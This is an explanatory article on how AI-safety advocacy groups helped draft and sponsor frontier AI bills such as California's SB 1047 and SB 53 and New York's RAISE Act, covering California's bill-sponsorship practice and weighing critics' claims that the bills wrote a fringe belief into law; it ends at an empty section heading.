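# AI-safety advocacy groups as drafters and sponsors of frontier AI bills

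## The bills, the groups and what it means to sponsor a bill

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws on AI models that are among the most capable of their time. American state lawmakers have mostly defined these "frontier models" by the computing power used to train them. From 2023 on, a few AI-safety advocacy groups helped write and promote such bills, first in California and then in New York and other states. The companies, investors and researchers who fought the bills objected to their costs and legal details. Many also claimed that a small circle of activists had persuaded legislators to write into law a fringe belief that AI might soon cause a catastrophe. Judging that claim first requires an understanding of the bills, the organisations behind them, and the Californian custom that lets an outside group formally sponsor a bill.

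### The three main bills

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* put the cost of such a model at over $100 million and described it as substantially more powerful than anything then in existence. Under the March 2024 version, as summarised in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous capabilities, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule them out had to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and follow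 a written safety protocol. It also could not train or release the model while there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for very large harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The legislature passed a softened version in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

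Newsom then asked a group of academics to study how the state should approach frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill in 2025, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it exactly a year after his veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the governor's office, lists the law's main provisions. Large developers must publish a safety framework, meaning a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. The state's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents, whistleblowers gain legal protection, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown duty and its ban on releasing a dangerous model.

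State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act. It passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), large developers must write, publish and follow safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on the developers, enforces the law. Hochul signed the bill in exchange for a follow-up law, known in New York as a chapter amendment, which was introduced in January 2026 and signed in March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan explain in *The new frontier* that the RAISE Act had differed markedly from SB 53 and that the amendment brought the two into close alignment.

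### The groups

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit, founded in 2022, that does technical research, trains researchers and advocates safety standards. Its executive director is the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Its home page gives its mission as *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. It has since moved closer to the defence world. Its 2026 announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, also introduced a new Washington institute to link AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

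Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a legally separate 501(c)(4) organisation, which American tax law allows to lobby far more freely than a charity. It was tiny when work on SB 1047 began. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a summary of its tax filings, gives a founding year of 2023, two employees and first-year revenue of $718,870. Siviq, which also collects nonprofit filings, puts its 2024 revenue at about $3.6 million and spending at about $2.4 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page lists Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff in Congress, as executive director. The wording of the group's stated purpose has changed from reducing societal-scale risks from AI, in the 2023 filing summary, to an emphasis on American leadership in AI and protection against national security threats, though its appeal to donors still mentions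 "global-scale risk".

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in 2020 while at high school in California. She wanted to campaign against a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. The group's members were students, and its first concerns were bias and civil rights. When Wiener launched SB 1047, Revanur described the group's role as giving young people input into a law that would protect later generations. Encode's staff overlaps with the Action Fund's. Nathan Calvin, who spoke at the launch as the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, later became Encode's general counsel.

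Economic Security California Action came to AI legislation from progressive economic policy. It is the California advocacy arm of the Economic Security Project, a national organisation founded in 2016 and best known for promoting guaranteed income, which means regular cash payments without conditions. It also campaigns against concentrated corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, backed SB 1047 for that reason. In the release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Olle talks about a market dominated by a handful of companies and about CalCompute, the public computing cluster the bill would have created for researchers and small firms. She does not mention catastrophe, whereas Calvin, in the same release, praises the bill for helping to avoid AI's "most severe risks". The three groups behind SB 1047 therefore had at least two different reasons for wanting it.

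The Secure AI Project is the youngest of the groups. Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside founded it after Wiener introduced SB 1047, to work on policies, many of them at state level, for reducing severe harms from advanced AI. Beckstead had earlier directed grants within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Some of the movement's donors fund work on AI risk. The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 with Encode and Economic Security California Action, taking the place the Action Fund had held on SB 1047.

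### What a sponsoring group does in California

In Congress and most states, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. The California State Assembly's *Glossary* calls that legislator the "author" and uses "sponsor" for the legislator, private individual or group who developed the measure and advocates its passage. SB 1047's author was Wiener, and its sponsors were the Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action.

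Sponsoring a bill can take a great deal of work. *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023), a guide for lobbyists whose clients want to sponsor one, advises the lobbyist to think of the bill as "truly your responsibility". The group starts with a problem and must be satisfied that a new law is the best remedy, since committee staff will ask. It researches earlier attempts, sounds out likely allies and opponents, and talks to the governor's staff. It then either drafts the bill or sketches the concept and leaves the first full text to the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyers. Next, it chooses a legislator to carry the bill, which LeBov and Micheli regard as one of the hardest decisions. They recommend having back-up names because the first choice often declines.

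After the bill is introduced, the group negotiates. The guide discusses whether to ask for more than the group needs at the start, to leave room for concessions, and warns that an ambitious opening text can make the bill a target. The group also finds witnesses for the committee hearings, where each has about two minutes to speak. LeBov and Micheli say that most members have made up their minds by then and that the meetings beforehand matter far more. The group then lobbies on the floor and with the governor's office, and if the governor vetoes the bill, it works out what to change before trying again. The move from SB 1047 to SB 53 closely fits that last step.

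Micheli (2024) describes a more modest role for sponsors in a later piece for the public, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. Critics say that legislators do not understand the bills that groups hand them and that the groups make all the decisions. Micheli replies that these critics misunderstand the process, because Legislative Counsel drafts every bill and amendment, and the legislative author's staff prepare committee papers, deal with opponents and lobby other offices. Both descriptions can be true of the same bill. Legislative Counsel puts a proposal into proper statutory form but does not judge whether the policy is wise. How much the legislator's office contributes beyond that varies from bill to bill.

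The label "sponsor" alone shows little about a group's role in a bill, because its meaning varies widely. In 2015, reporters at KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, asked legislative staff what made a group a bill's sponsor. The answers in KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* range from bringing the idea and helping to write the language to merely sharing the lawmaker's priorities. An official of the California Labor Federation described working closely with the legislative author and playing a large part in the public campaign, but did not mention drafting. The investigation also found that lobbyists can draft language for a bill without being named its sponsor. Airline lobbyists had drafted language to change how commercial aircraft are taxed, according to two people who attended a private meeting about it in Senator Jerry Hill's office.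 Hill's resulting bill listed no sponsoring group, because he considered a bill sponsored only if outsiders controlled it from start to finish, including amendments.

A group enters the official record as a bill's sponsor through a questionnaire that the committee sends to the legislative author's office before a hearing. In one example, the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Background Information Request*, the first question is whether the bill has a sponsor. The office supplies the name of the organisation and a contact's name, telephone number and email address. The form has no space for what the organisation did. Committee staff may copy the answers word for word into their published analysis, where the public can find the sponsor's name. According to KQED, no rule of either house required the legislative author to disclose a sponsor.

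New York has no equivalent. The New York State Senate describes the RAISE Act as "sponsored by" Gounardes and Bores, the two lawmakers who carried it, and the bill's papers have no standard place to name an outside group that proposed or drafted it. Illinois also uses "sponsor" for legislators. People and organisations there can file witness slips, short public notices of support or opposition for a committee hearing, but a slip does not show whether the organisation also wrote the text. Outside drafting in either state therefore becomes known mainly when someone involved talks about it. Of the three bills, the two Californian ones are where the groups' names are easiest to find, but this does not mean that outsiders did less in New York.

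### Four kinds of involvement and the evidence for each

People who argue about who "wrote" these bills often mean different things by the word. An outside group may come up with the idea, draft text, negotiate amendments, or campaign for the bill. One group can do all four, and SB 1047's opponents tended to assume that its sponsoring groups had. But evidence that a group did one of these things is weak evidence that it did the others.

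The origin of a bill is the hardest thing to establish, because ideas about AI regulation were circulating in many places by 2023. A committee analysis that names a sponsoring group is some evidence. Dated correspondence in which the group first proposes the measure would be better, as would matching accounts from the group and the legislator's staff. Even then, the idea may have come from someone else earlier. For example, the launch release for SB 1047 names Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, as a supporter, but he calls the bill a major step toward requirements he had recommended to legislators.

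Drafts showing who wrote what and when, as they passed between the group, the legislator's office and Legislative Counsel, would settle who drafted a bill. The public rarely sees these, because California's open-records law for the legislature exempts preliminary drafts. Anyone can compare a bill's published versions to see which words changed, but not who supplied them. Sometimes a group publishes its own text in advance, which lets anyone check a later bill for borrowed wording. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy offered congressional offices a complete AI safety bill, with permits, independent audits and emergency powers, along with a section-by-section explanation, and invited them to use part or all of it.

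In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared bills on other subjects from all fifty states with known model texts. They found more than 10,000 bills that legislators had largely copied over eight years, of which more than 2,100 had become law. This method finds only bills whose model text has been published or leaked. It would miss a bill that a group drafted privately with one senator, which is the usual arrangement in California.

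Public records show only part of how a bill was negotiated. A footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 concerns a phrase in the definition of a covered model. The phrase should have been removed in an earlier round of amendments but was left in by mistake, and Wiener, the bill's legislative author, had agreed to take it out. The footnote does not identify who asked for either amendment. Finding out would require letters setting out the demands, or accounts from people who took part in the negotiations. Much of this bargaining happens before any public session. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom that analyses every word spoken in the legislature, found that the average bill of 2025 got 32 minutes of public discussion, often after private negotiations with lobbyists.

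Campaigning is the most visible of the four. It appears in testimony, press statements, letters of support and the quarterly reports in which lobbyists' employers list the bills they worked on. The reports don't describe the work, however, and LAist notes that California does not require disclosure of which offices or staff members met the lobbyists. The letters go into an online portal closed to the public, and staff provide them on request, one bill at a time. KPBS's *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) reports that legislators killed two lobbying-transparency bills in 2026. Letters also show only who supports a bill. Several well-known scientists and retired defence officials endorsed SB 1047 at its launch, but that is not evidence that they drafted it.

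### How common group-sponsored bills are

The political scientist Mary Kroeger coded California legislative committee analyses from 1993 to 2014 to find bills that named a group outside the legislature as a sponsor. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022) reports that 40% of bills introduced, and over 60% of those that became law, listed such a sponsor.

The practice had caused a stir some years before. In 2010 the San Jose Mercury News published a long investigation by Karen de Sá, whose findings the Columbia Journalism Review quotes at length: more than 1,800 bills in the 2007–08 session, about 39% of the total, had outside sponsors, and these made up 60% of the new laws. About half of the group-sponsored bills passed, against about a fifth of the rest, according to California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*. Those success rates imply that group-sponsored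 bills should account for some 61% of new laws, so the figures agree. (KQED later gave 60% as the share of group-sponsored bills that passed in that session, which appears to be a misreading.)

Later counts are much lower. Consumer Watchdog describes a Mercury News follow-up that covered the next session. A Sacramento Bee story, still available as Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation*, covered 2011–12, and KQED's count covered 2013–14 and the first months of 2015.

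| Session | Bills listing a sponsoring group | New laws listing one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2014 | 40% | over 60% | Kroeger |
| 2007–08 | 39% | 60% | Columbia Journalism Review |
| 2009–10 | 37% | over half | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2011–12 | 27% | no figure | Lake Tahoe News |
| 2013–14 | 15% | about 23% (calculated) | KQED |
| 2015, to 13 April | 5% | no figure | KQED |

Groups probably didn't lose interest in writing laws that quickly. One legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the Capitol had learned from the 2010 coverage to stop identifying so many bills as having sponsors. Some of the drop may also be due to KQED's method, which was to search the analyses for variants of one phrase and could have missed groups named in other words. Kroeger trusts the record more. In *Supporting Information* (2022), she argues that legislators follow a strong norm of naming the group even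 though no statute requires it. Her best examples are awkward sponsors. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds is listed as the sponsor of a bill in 2001–02, and two companies that the FBI had invented for a corruption sting are listed in the late 1980s as sponsors of bills that undercover agents had written. But her examples all predate the 2010 articles, and even if some legislators named embarrassing partners, others could have left them out.

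Wiener was fairly open about who sponsored SB 1047. He named and quoted all three groups in the press release launching the bill, although the law did not then require him to name any. The charge that outsiders hid their part in the bill therefore needs evidence other than how the sponsors were listed.

Group-sponsored bills are also more likely to become law. In 2013–14, 67% of them did, compared with 43% of all bills, according to KQED's *Bills sponsored in Sacramento by outside groups usually become law*. That session, 116 legislators carried at least one group-sponsored bill, all but four of those who carried any bills. Kroeger compared sponsored and unsponsored bills after matching them on length, urgency, local scope, number of cosponsors and whether the legislative author belonged to the majority party. The sponsored bills were about 39 percentage points more likely to become law.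 Much of this difference came from state agencies and local governments, which sponsor many bills. For bills with at least one sponsor of another kind, a category that includes the AI groups, the difference was about 21 points.

Kroeger also tested whether hidden sponsorship could have produced the result. If groups keep their names off bills they expect to fail, some of the failures counted as unsponsored are really theirs, and their success rate looks better than it is. She reclassified random samples of the failed, unsponsored bills as sponsored and reran the comparison. Reclassifying 15% of them reduced the advantage from 44 points to 28, and it vanished only when she reclassified half. That would mean groups stood behind 60% of all bills introduced, which she grants may be plausible, although she thinks concealment on that scale is unlikely.

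None of this shows that the groups cause bills to pass. Experienced organisations pick winnable causes and capable legislators, and Kroeger's matching cannot account for how popular or well prepared a proposal was. The figures are also limited evidence about technology bills, which made up 69 of the 8,534 Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 that she sorted by topic. The average bill with a sponsoring group did not face the opposition that SB 1047 did, and in her data for 2011–12, bills with recorded opposition from any group were markedly less likely to pass.

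Outside groups routinely had a formal role in Californian bills, so if that role made SB 1047 illegitimate, it would do the same to a large share of the state's laws since the 1990s. Some critics would accept that conclusion. The Mercury News presented its 39% figure as a scandal, and legislative leaders responded by proposing rule changes, according to the Goldsmith Awards' *Sponsored Bills in Sacramento*. The newspaper's examples, though, were of groups writing rules for their own profit. Plumbing manufacturers, for instance, arranged for industry-friendly laboratories to replace state regulators in testing taps for lead. Critics of the AI-safety groups mostly complain that the groups were sincere but wrong, or at least unrepresentative, which a count of sponsored bills cannot settle. Joe Simitian, a former state senator, told KQED that there was nothing intrinsically wrong with a sponsored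 bill, and that the legislator had to ask whether it served a narrow interest or the broad public one.

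## The opponents' argument, premise by premise

SB 1047's opponents rarely set out their case against its sponsoring groups as a complete argument. They made it piecemeal in podcasts, tweets and newsletters, alongside complaints about legal liability and open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Several of the bill's best-known critics never made that case.

### Critics who called the view fringe

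Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, made the fullest version of the charge in an August 2024 essay for the online magazine Pirate Wires. Ball (2024), in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, wrote that the Center for AI Safety had sponsored the bill, "drafting it in all but name", and called Hendrycks its intellectual driving force. (Formally, the sponsoring group was the Action Fund.)

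Much of the essay is about timing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, policymakers felt they had to do something about AI. According to Ball, "doomers" led almost all the groups then working on AI policy, and legislators turned to these groups because "they were the only ones who showed up". In Washington, other experts soon joined in. More than 150 people attended a series of Senate forums that began in autumn 2023, and the report that followed in May 2024 largely advised against rushing into onerous rules. Ball saw no such correction in Sacramento. He described the AI-safety community as an echo chamber in "a parallel universe", preoccupied with AI that feigns good intentions or rapidly improves itself, and he counted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the "handful of academics" who lent it credibility. He also pointed to the community's donors, the enforcement jobs that a new law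 might create for the people who helped write it, and a startup of Hendrycks's that might have sold compliance services.

Ball's evidence for the drafting claim is thin. He cites the sponsorship, a label that Californian offices use loosely, and a remark by Calvin that the Center created its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. That remark suggests Wiener sought help. Ball also says Wiener wanted California to regulate technology for the whole country, which would have made him receptive to any group that approached him.

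The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz mostly attacked the belief, and less so the people who held it. On 19 June, one of its partners, Midha (2024), said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that legislators had fixed on "entirely non-existent concerns" and that the safety worries were "largely science fiction and theoretical". Midha accepted that AI might help criminals with phishing and deepfakes, and wanted the law to pursue those criminals. Another partner, Martin Casado, was more interested in where the bill had come from. Metacast's notes to a podcast with Casado list a discussion of who was funding the bill and give Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as its "origin point". They also mention "Baptists vs bootleggers", an economist's phrase for an alliance between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who would profit from it. In December, after Newsom had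 vetoed the bill, Fortune published a commentary by Casado (2024), *a16z partner Martin Casado: Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*.

Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, tweeted "EA just doing EA things" in reply to a list of organisations with ties to effective altruism that backed the bill (Goldman, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, July 2024). The tweet would persuade only readers who already think little of the movement.

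Andrew Ng, a founder of the research team Google Brain, took a position close to Ball's after the veto. In his newsletter article *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) wrote that "AI safety" had come to mean speculative risks with little basis in science, which left room for lobbying that could enrich a few people. He added that some parts of society, which he did not name, had incentives to use "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence to advance their agendas".

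### Critics who objected to something else

Ng (2024) had earlier made a different objection. *Blenders Versus Bombs* compared an AI model with an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, so regulators should set rules for the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. Ng thought that this applied to AI because nobody knows how to build a model that others cannot adapt to do harm. Anyone with an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can train away its safeguards.

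Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In the comments under his post *In Support of SB 1047*, he imagined a developer that finds its model can help start a pandemic, trains it to refuse, and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals and a third starts the pandemic. Aaronson would hold the developer partly responsible, and he thought the point of the law was to discourage such a release. He and Ng disagree about who should bear the risk, and they would disagree no matter who had drafted the bill.

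In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…*, published in Fortune on 6 August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called SB 1047 "well-meaning". She feared that developers would become defensive if they had to answer for other people's misuse, that a mandatory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open models, and that university research would suffer. She did not mention activists or effective altruism, and she offered to work with Wiener on another bill. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he read the latest version, the shutdown duty did not reach open models once they had left the developer's control. Li later served on the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025), the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had rejected,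 apart from legal liability. This suggests that Li objected to the bill's methods more than to its aim.

On 2 August, six weeks after Midha had called the dangers non-existent, even Andreessen Horowitz made a different argument in a formal letter to Wiener (a16z, 2024). The firm said it was confident that he meant to protect Californians, but raised legal objections to the bill's shifting thresholds, penalties for perjury, vague duties and interference with interstate commerce. It also called the bill unnecessary because federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

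Most of the organised opposition made similar arguments. In a letter that over 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, Y Combinator warned of harm to California's technology economy. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, complained of burdens on open development. In a coalition letter, the R Street Institute predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. An *Open Letter* with 228 signatories, the first of them professors at Berkeley, asked Newsom to veto the bill on the same grounds, though it also called for regulation to be "grounded in evidence". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied to the concerns about open models that amendments had limited key duties to models under the developer's control and had set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, the further training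 of an existing model.

The congressional Democrats fall between the two camps. On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). She also objected that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties. But she was confident of Wiener's good intentions and supported the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. Eight days later she and seven other Californian members wrote to Newsom. One of them, Ro Khanna, agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was needed but worried about small businesses (statement reprinted in Opportunity Now, *Silicon Valley Reps*).

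In a statement quoted by KQED, Nancy Pelosi said that many in Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She thought it would do more harm than good to California's efforts to lead on AI, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). "Ill informed" could be a complaint about who had been advising Sacramento, but she did not say so. She also rejected the suggestion that she opposed the bill to help her daughter, a possible rival to Wiener for Pelosi's House seat.

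### The five premises

Put together, the charge has five premises:

1. The sponsoring groups determined the bills' text.
2. The text embodies their view that AI may soon cause a catastrophe.
3. Few people outside their own circle hold that view.
4. The danger is not near.
5. The groups serve undisclosed funders or their own interests.

The conclusion is that the bills wrote a fringe belief in near-term catastrophe into law, and that legislators should have refused to pass them.

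Few critics need every premise for their argument. Trade associations, for instance, relied on the fourth when they called the harms "entirely theoretical" in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

| Critic | Objection | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | A small movement wrote its ideology into the bill | All five |
| Tan, in Goldman | The bill is effective altruism's project | 1 or 2, and 3 |
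| Ng, after the veto | Interested parties use science fiction to pass laws | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Midha | The bill is aimed at imaginary dangers | 2 and 4 |
| Lofgren, for the House Science Committee Democrats | The bill favours hypothetical risks over proven ones | 2 and 4 |
| NetChoice | Nobody has yet caused such harms with AI | 4 |
| Ng, before the veto | The law should regulate uses, not technology | None |
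| Li | Liability and shutdown duties would hurt research and open models | None |
| a16z, in its letter | The duties are vague, costly and unconstitutional | None |
| Pelosi, in KQED | The bill is well meant but ill informed | None |

Most of these objections, including Li's and NetChoice's, do not depend on how much of SB 1047 the sponsoring groups wrote.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The first half of the conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. If a bill embodies a view that few people hold, it puts a fringe view into law, even if a legislator wrote it unaided. The first premise explains how the view got into the bill. The second half, that legislators should have refused, also requires either that the view is wrong, which is roughly the fourth premise, or that legislators should not act on minority views even when those views are right. No critic defended that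 last principle.

The argument also works only if "that view" has a single meaning that makes both premises true. Lofgren wrote of existential risks, and Midha of rogue machines out of *The Terminator*. On 11 August Wiener (2024) replied, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the bill dealt with harms that were catastrophic "though not necessarily existential", such as a new pathogen or a cyberattack that shuts down the electric grid. If the view is that AI may soon wipe out humanity, opponents can more easily argue that few people hold it, but they will struggle to show that the bill embodies it, because the bill's definition of critical harm does not require extinction. If the view is that a model might help someone kill a great many people, the bill plainly embodies it, and opponents have to show that this milder belief is rare.

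Some critics regarded the milder version as a disguise. The newsletter From the New World accused effective altruists of recasting a bill about slowing AI research as one about bioterrorism. It quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, as saying that many people at other organisations agree with the institute but give a "watered-down version" in public. This is some evidence about motives, but courts would have applied the definition in the statute, whatever the bill's supporters privately expected. Aaronson called the bill "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank", pointing out that it would have been of little use to someone who feared a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

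A bill's origin doesn't settle its merit either. SB 53 had largely the same sponsoring groups as SB 1047, yet Ball told Transformer in September 2025 that although SB 53 would not relieve most Americans' worries about AI, "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". His milder view of SB 53 presumably had more to do with the bill's text than with the people behind it.

Still, a proposal's origin can be useful evidence when legislators can't judge it for themselves. Few state senators know whether a threshold of 10^26 operations picks out dangerous models, so they rely on advice. Outsiders may then take a lopsided vote as a sign that the advice stood up to scrutiny. If all the advice came from one side, the vote is hardly better evidence than that side's own word. This is the best part of Ball's case, but it fits the Senate vote on SB 1047 better than the Assembly vote. The Senate passed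 the bill by 32 to 1 in May 2024, and a month later Midha said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". By the time the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 in late August, Meta, OpenAI, most of the venture capital industry, Pelosi and Lofgren had come out against it. Wiener also says that he published an outline in September 2023 and spent the following year consulting startups, large companies, investors and academics.

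A bill's origin also matters when it leaves important decisions to officials who have not yet been appointed. The version that Andreessen Horowitz criticised in early August would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, redefine which models the law covered from 2027, with no limits on how it did so. Ball thought that people who had helped draft the law would be well placed to enforce it, and he said that the Center for AI Safety had already proposed strict rules for models above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. It was therefore fair to ask what the future regulators might believe. The only opposing argument that made sense to Aaronson was a more general form of this worry, that the bill was a "stalking horse" for much harsher rules. He answered that it would count equally against any regulation of AI. That answers the general worry well, but the specific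 worry about the new body called for a change to the bill.

The fourth premise also has problems. NetChoice cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently, but a person could use a model to help build a weapon without it having that ability. Aaronson argued that anyone who can't imagine current AI causing serious harm should not mind a liability rule that matters only after such harm occurs. A commenter on his post replied that developers would have to write and file safety plans in any case, and that the expense would be pure waste if the danger never came. Ball, the most thorough critic of the sponsoring groups, has since told an interviewer that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research is a real threat.

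### The objection from present-day harms

Researchers who study AI's existing harms had a separate complaint. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit created by former Google ethical AI researchers, told reporters that SB 1047 showed lawmakers paying too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. According to KQED, Hanna would rather they had considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination, and had set standards for government contractors. If the legislature's attention is limited, this argument about priorities would hold even if fear of catastrophe were common and reasonable.

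Hanna's side of the debate has little in common with Ball's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, Ball said that AI ethics people on the progressive left "hate tech" and could not accept that large technology companies were about to do something meaningful. But Li and Lofgren both complained that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes.

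Wiener replied that the legislature considers bills one at a time. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Fortune. His letter to Lofgren listed nine other AI bills from the same session, on topics such as election deepfakes, sexual images, digital replicas of dead performers and automated decisions. He said the session had begun with more than 50 AI bills and about 30 were still under consideration. Some of the companies fighting SB 1047, he said, were fighting those as well. By early September the legislature had passed three bills on deceptive election material, one that made it a crime to create child pornography with generative AI, and others that required AI companies to offer detection tools and state agencies to assess the risks of using generative AI.

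The legislature acted on present-day harms in 2024, but it did less about the ones Hanna named. Two of Wiener's nine bills failed within weeks of his letter, including the only one aimed at discrimination, AB 2930 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill would have required developers to assess the impact of their systems and imposed fines of $25,000 for each use of discriminatory AI. None of the nine dealt with facial recognition.

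However, critics who say SB 1047 crowded out such measures would need evidence that it took votes, time or allies away from those measures. AB 2930's failure has a simpler explanation. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, and nearly 100 companies opposed it, including a health insurer, a dating app and a drug maker. The Senate Appropriations Committee then narrowed the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. At least some of the people working on present-day harms evidently did not see the frontier bills as competition. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, said its failure was one reason for "gaping holes" in the state's rules, but she also considered the passage of SB 1047 important progress. A year later, California Assembly staff recorded support for SB 53 from a large coalition that included civil society and labour groups as well as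 AI-safety organisations.

### How the sponsoring groups answered

The sponsoring groups and their allies had an answer to each premise. They did not deny helping with SB 1047, and 80,000 Hours introduced the Action Fund's Calvin as someone who had "helped shape" it, but they presented the bill as Wiener's and said it followed long consultation. Bengio (2024) wrote that leading AI and legal experts had been involved in developing it. Hendrycks said the bill was about national security, particularly protecting critical infrastructure, and Encode's Sunny Gandhi described the group's concerns as "super-reasonable". Supporters answered the claim that few people shared those concerns by naming eminent scientists who did. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) warned of severe risks from the next generation of models and called the bill the "bare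 minimum for effective regulation". On timing, the bill's defenders argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that many of the leading developers had already promised the White House that they would do much of what it required. On motives, Hendrycks turned the accusation back on the bill's opponents, saying that venture capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content".

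## Who wrote SB 1047

Nearly everything known about the writing of SB 1047 comes from people who campaigned for or against the bill. The drafts that Wiener's office and the three sponsoring groups exchanged before February 2024 are not public. Both sides agree that Wiener wanted a bill, asked for help, and got it from the sponsoring groups, but they disagree about how much of the text he left to those groups.

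### From the salons to a full text

Wiener was reportedly discussing AI safety as early as March 2023. According to the New York Times, he went that year to a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the technology's future. Calvin, speaking for the Action Fund, similarly told 80,000 Hours that people at San Francisco get-togethers talked about AI risks a lot and that the senator became "really taken with" the subject. Some of those people presumably belonged to the AI-safety movement, so Wiener may well have encountered its ideas before he encountered its organisations.

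In September 2023 Wiener published an intent bill, which states a legislator's goals and leaves the working provisions for later. By Calvin's account, Wiener then looked for organisations that could turn it into detailed legislation, and contacted the Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The groups put "technical meat on the bones" of his intentions, and he introduced SB 1047 five months after the intent bill.

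The order of the earliest contacts is less clear. In a podcast recorded in May 2024, Calvin said the Center for AI Safety had set up the Action Fund partly because it was getting many inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Brandon Gorrell quoted him in a hostile Pirate Wires article that July. Calvin later told the magazine that the Action Fund was created after Wiener had asked about sponsorship. In the magazine's corrected account, however, Wiener contacted the Center, the Center set up the Action Fund as its lobbying arm, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to sponsor the bill.

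These versions aren't entirely consistent, but in all of them Wiener approached the groups. Calvin is the source for every version, and it suited him to say the groups were invited. However, Gorrell and Ball accepted this part of his account, even though it would have suited them better to say that activists had sought out a senator.

Ball argued that effective altruists had been in touch with Wiener for years through housing policy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, had given about $5 million to the campaign for more homebuilding, a cause Wiener championed. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of this by the time it sponsored one of his housing bills. A common funder could have made introductions easier, but Ball gives no example of anyone using the housing connection to talk to Wiener about AI.

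### The claim that Dan Hendrycks drafted the bill

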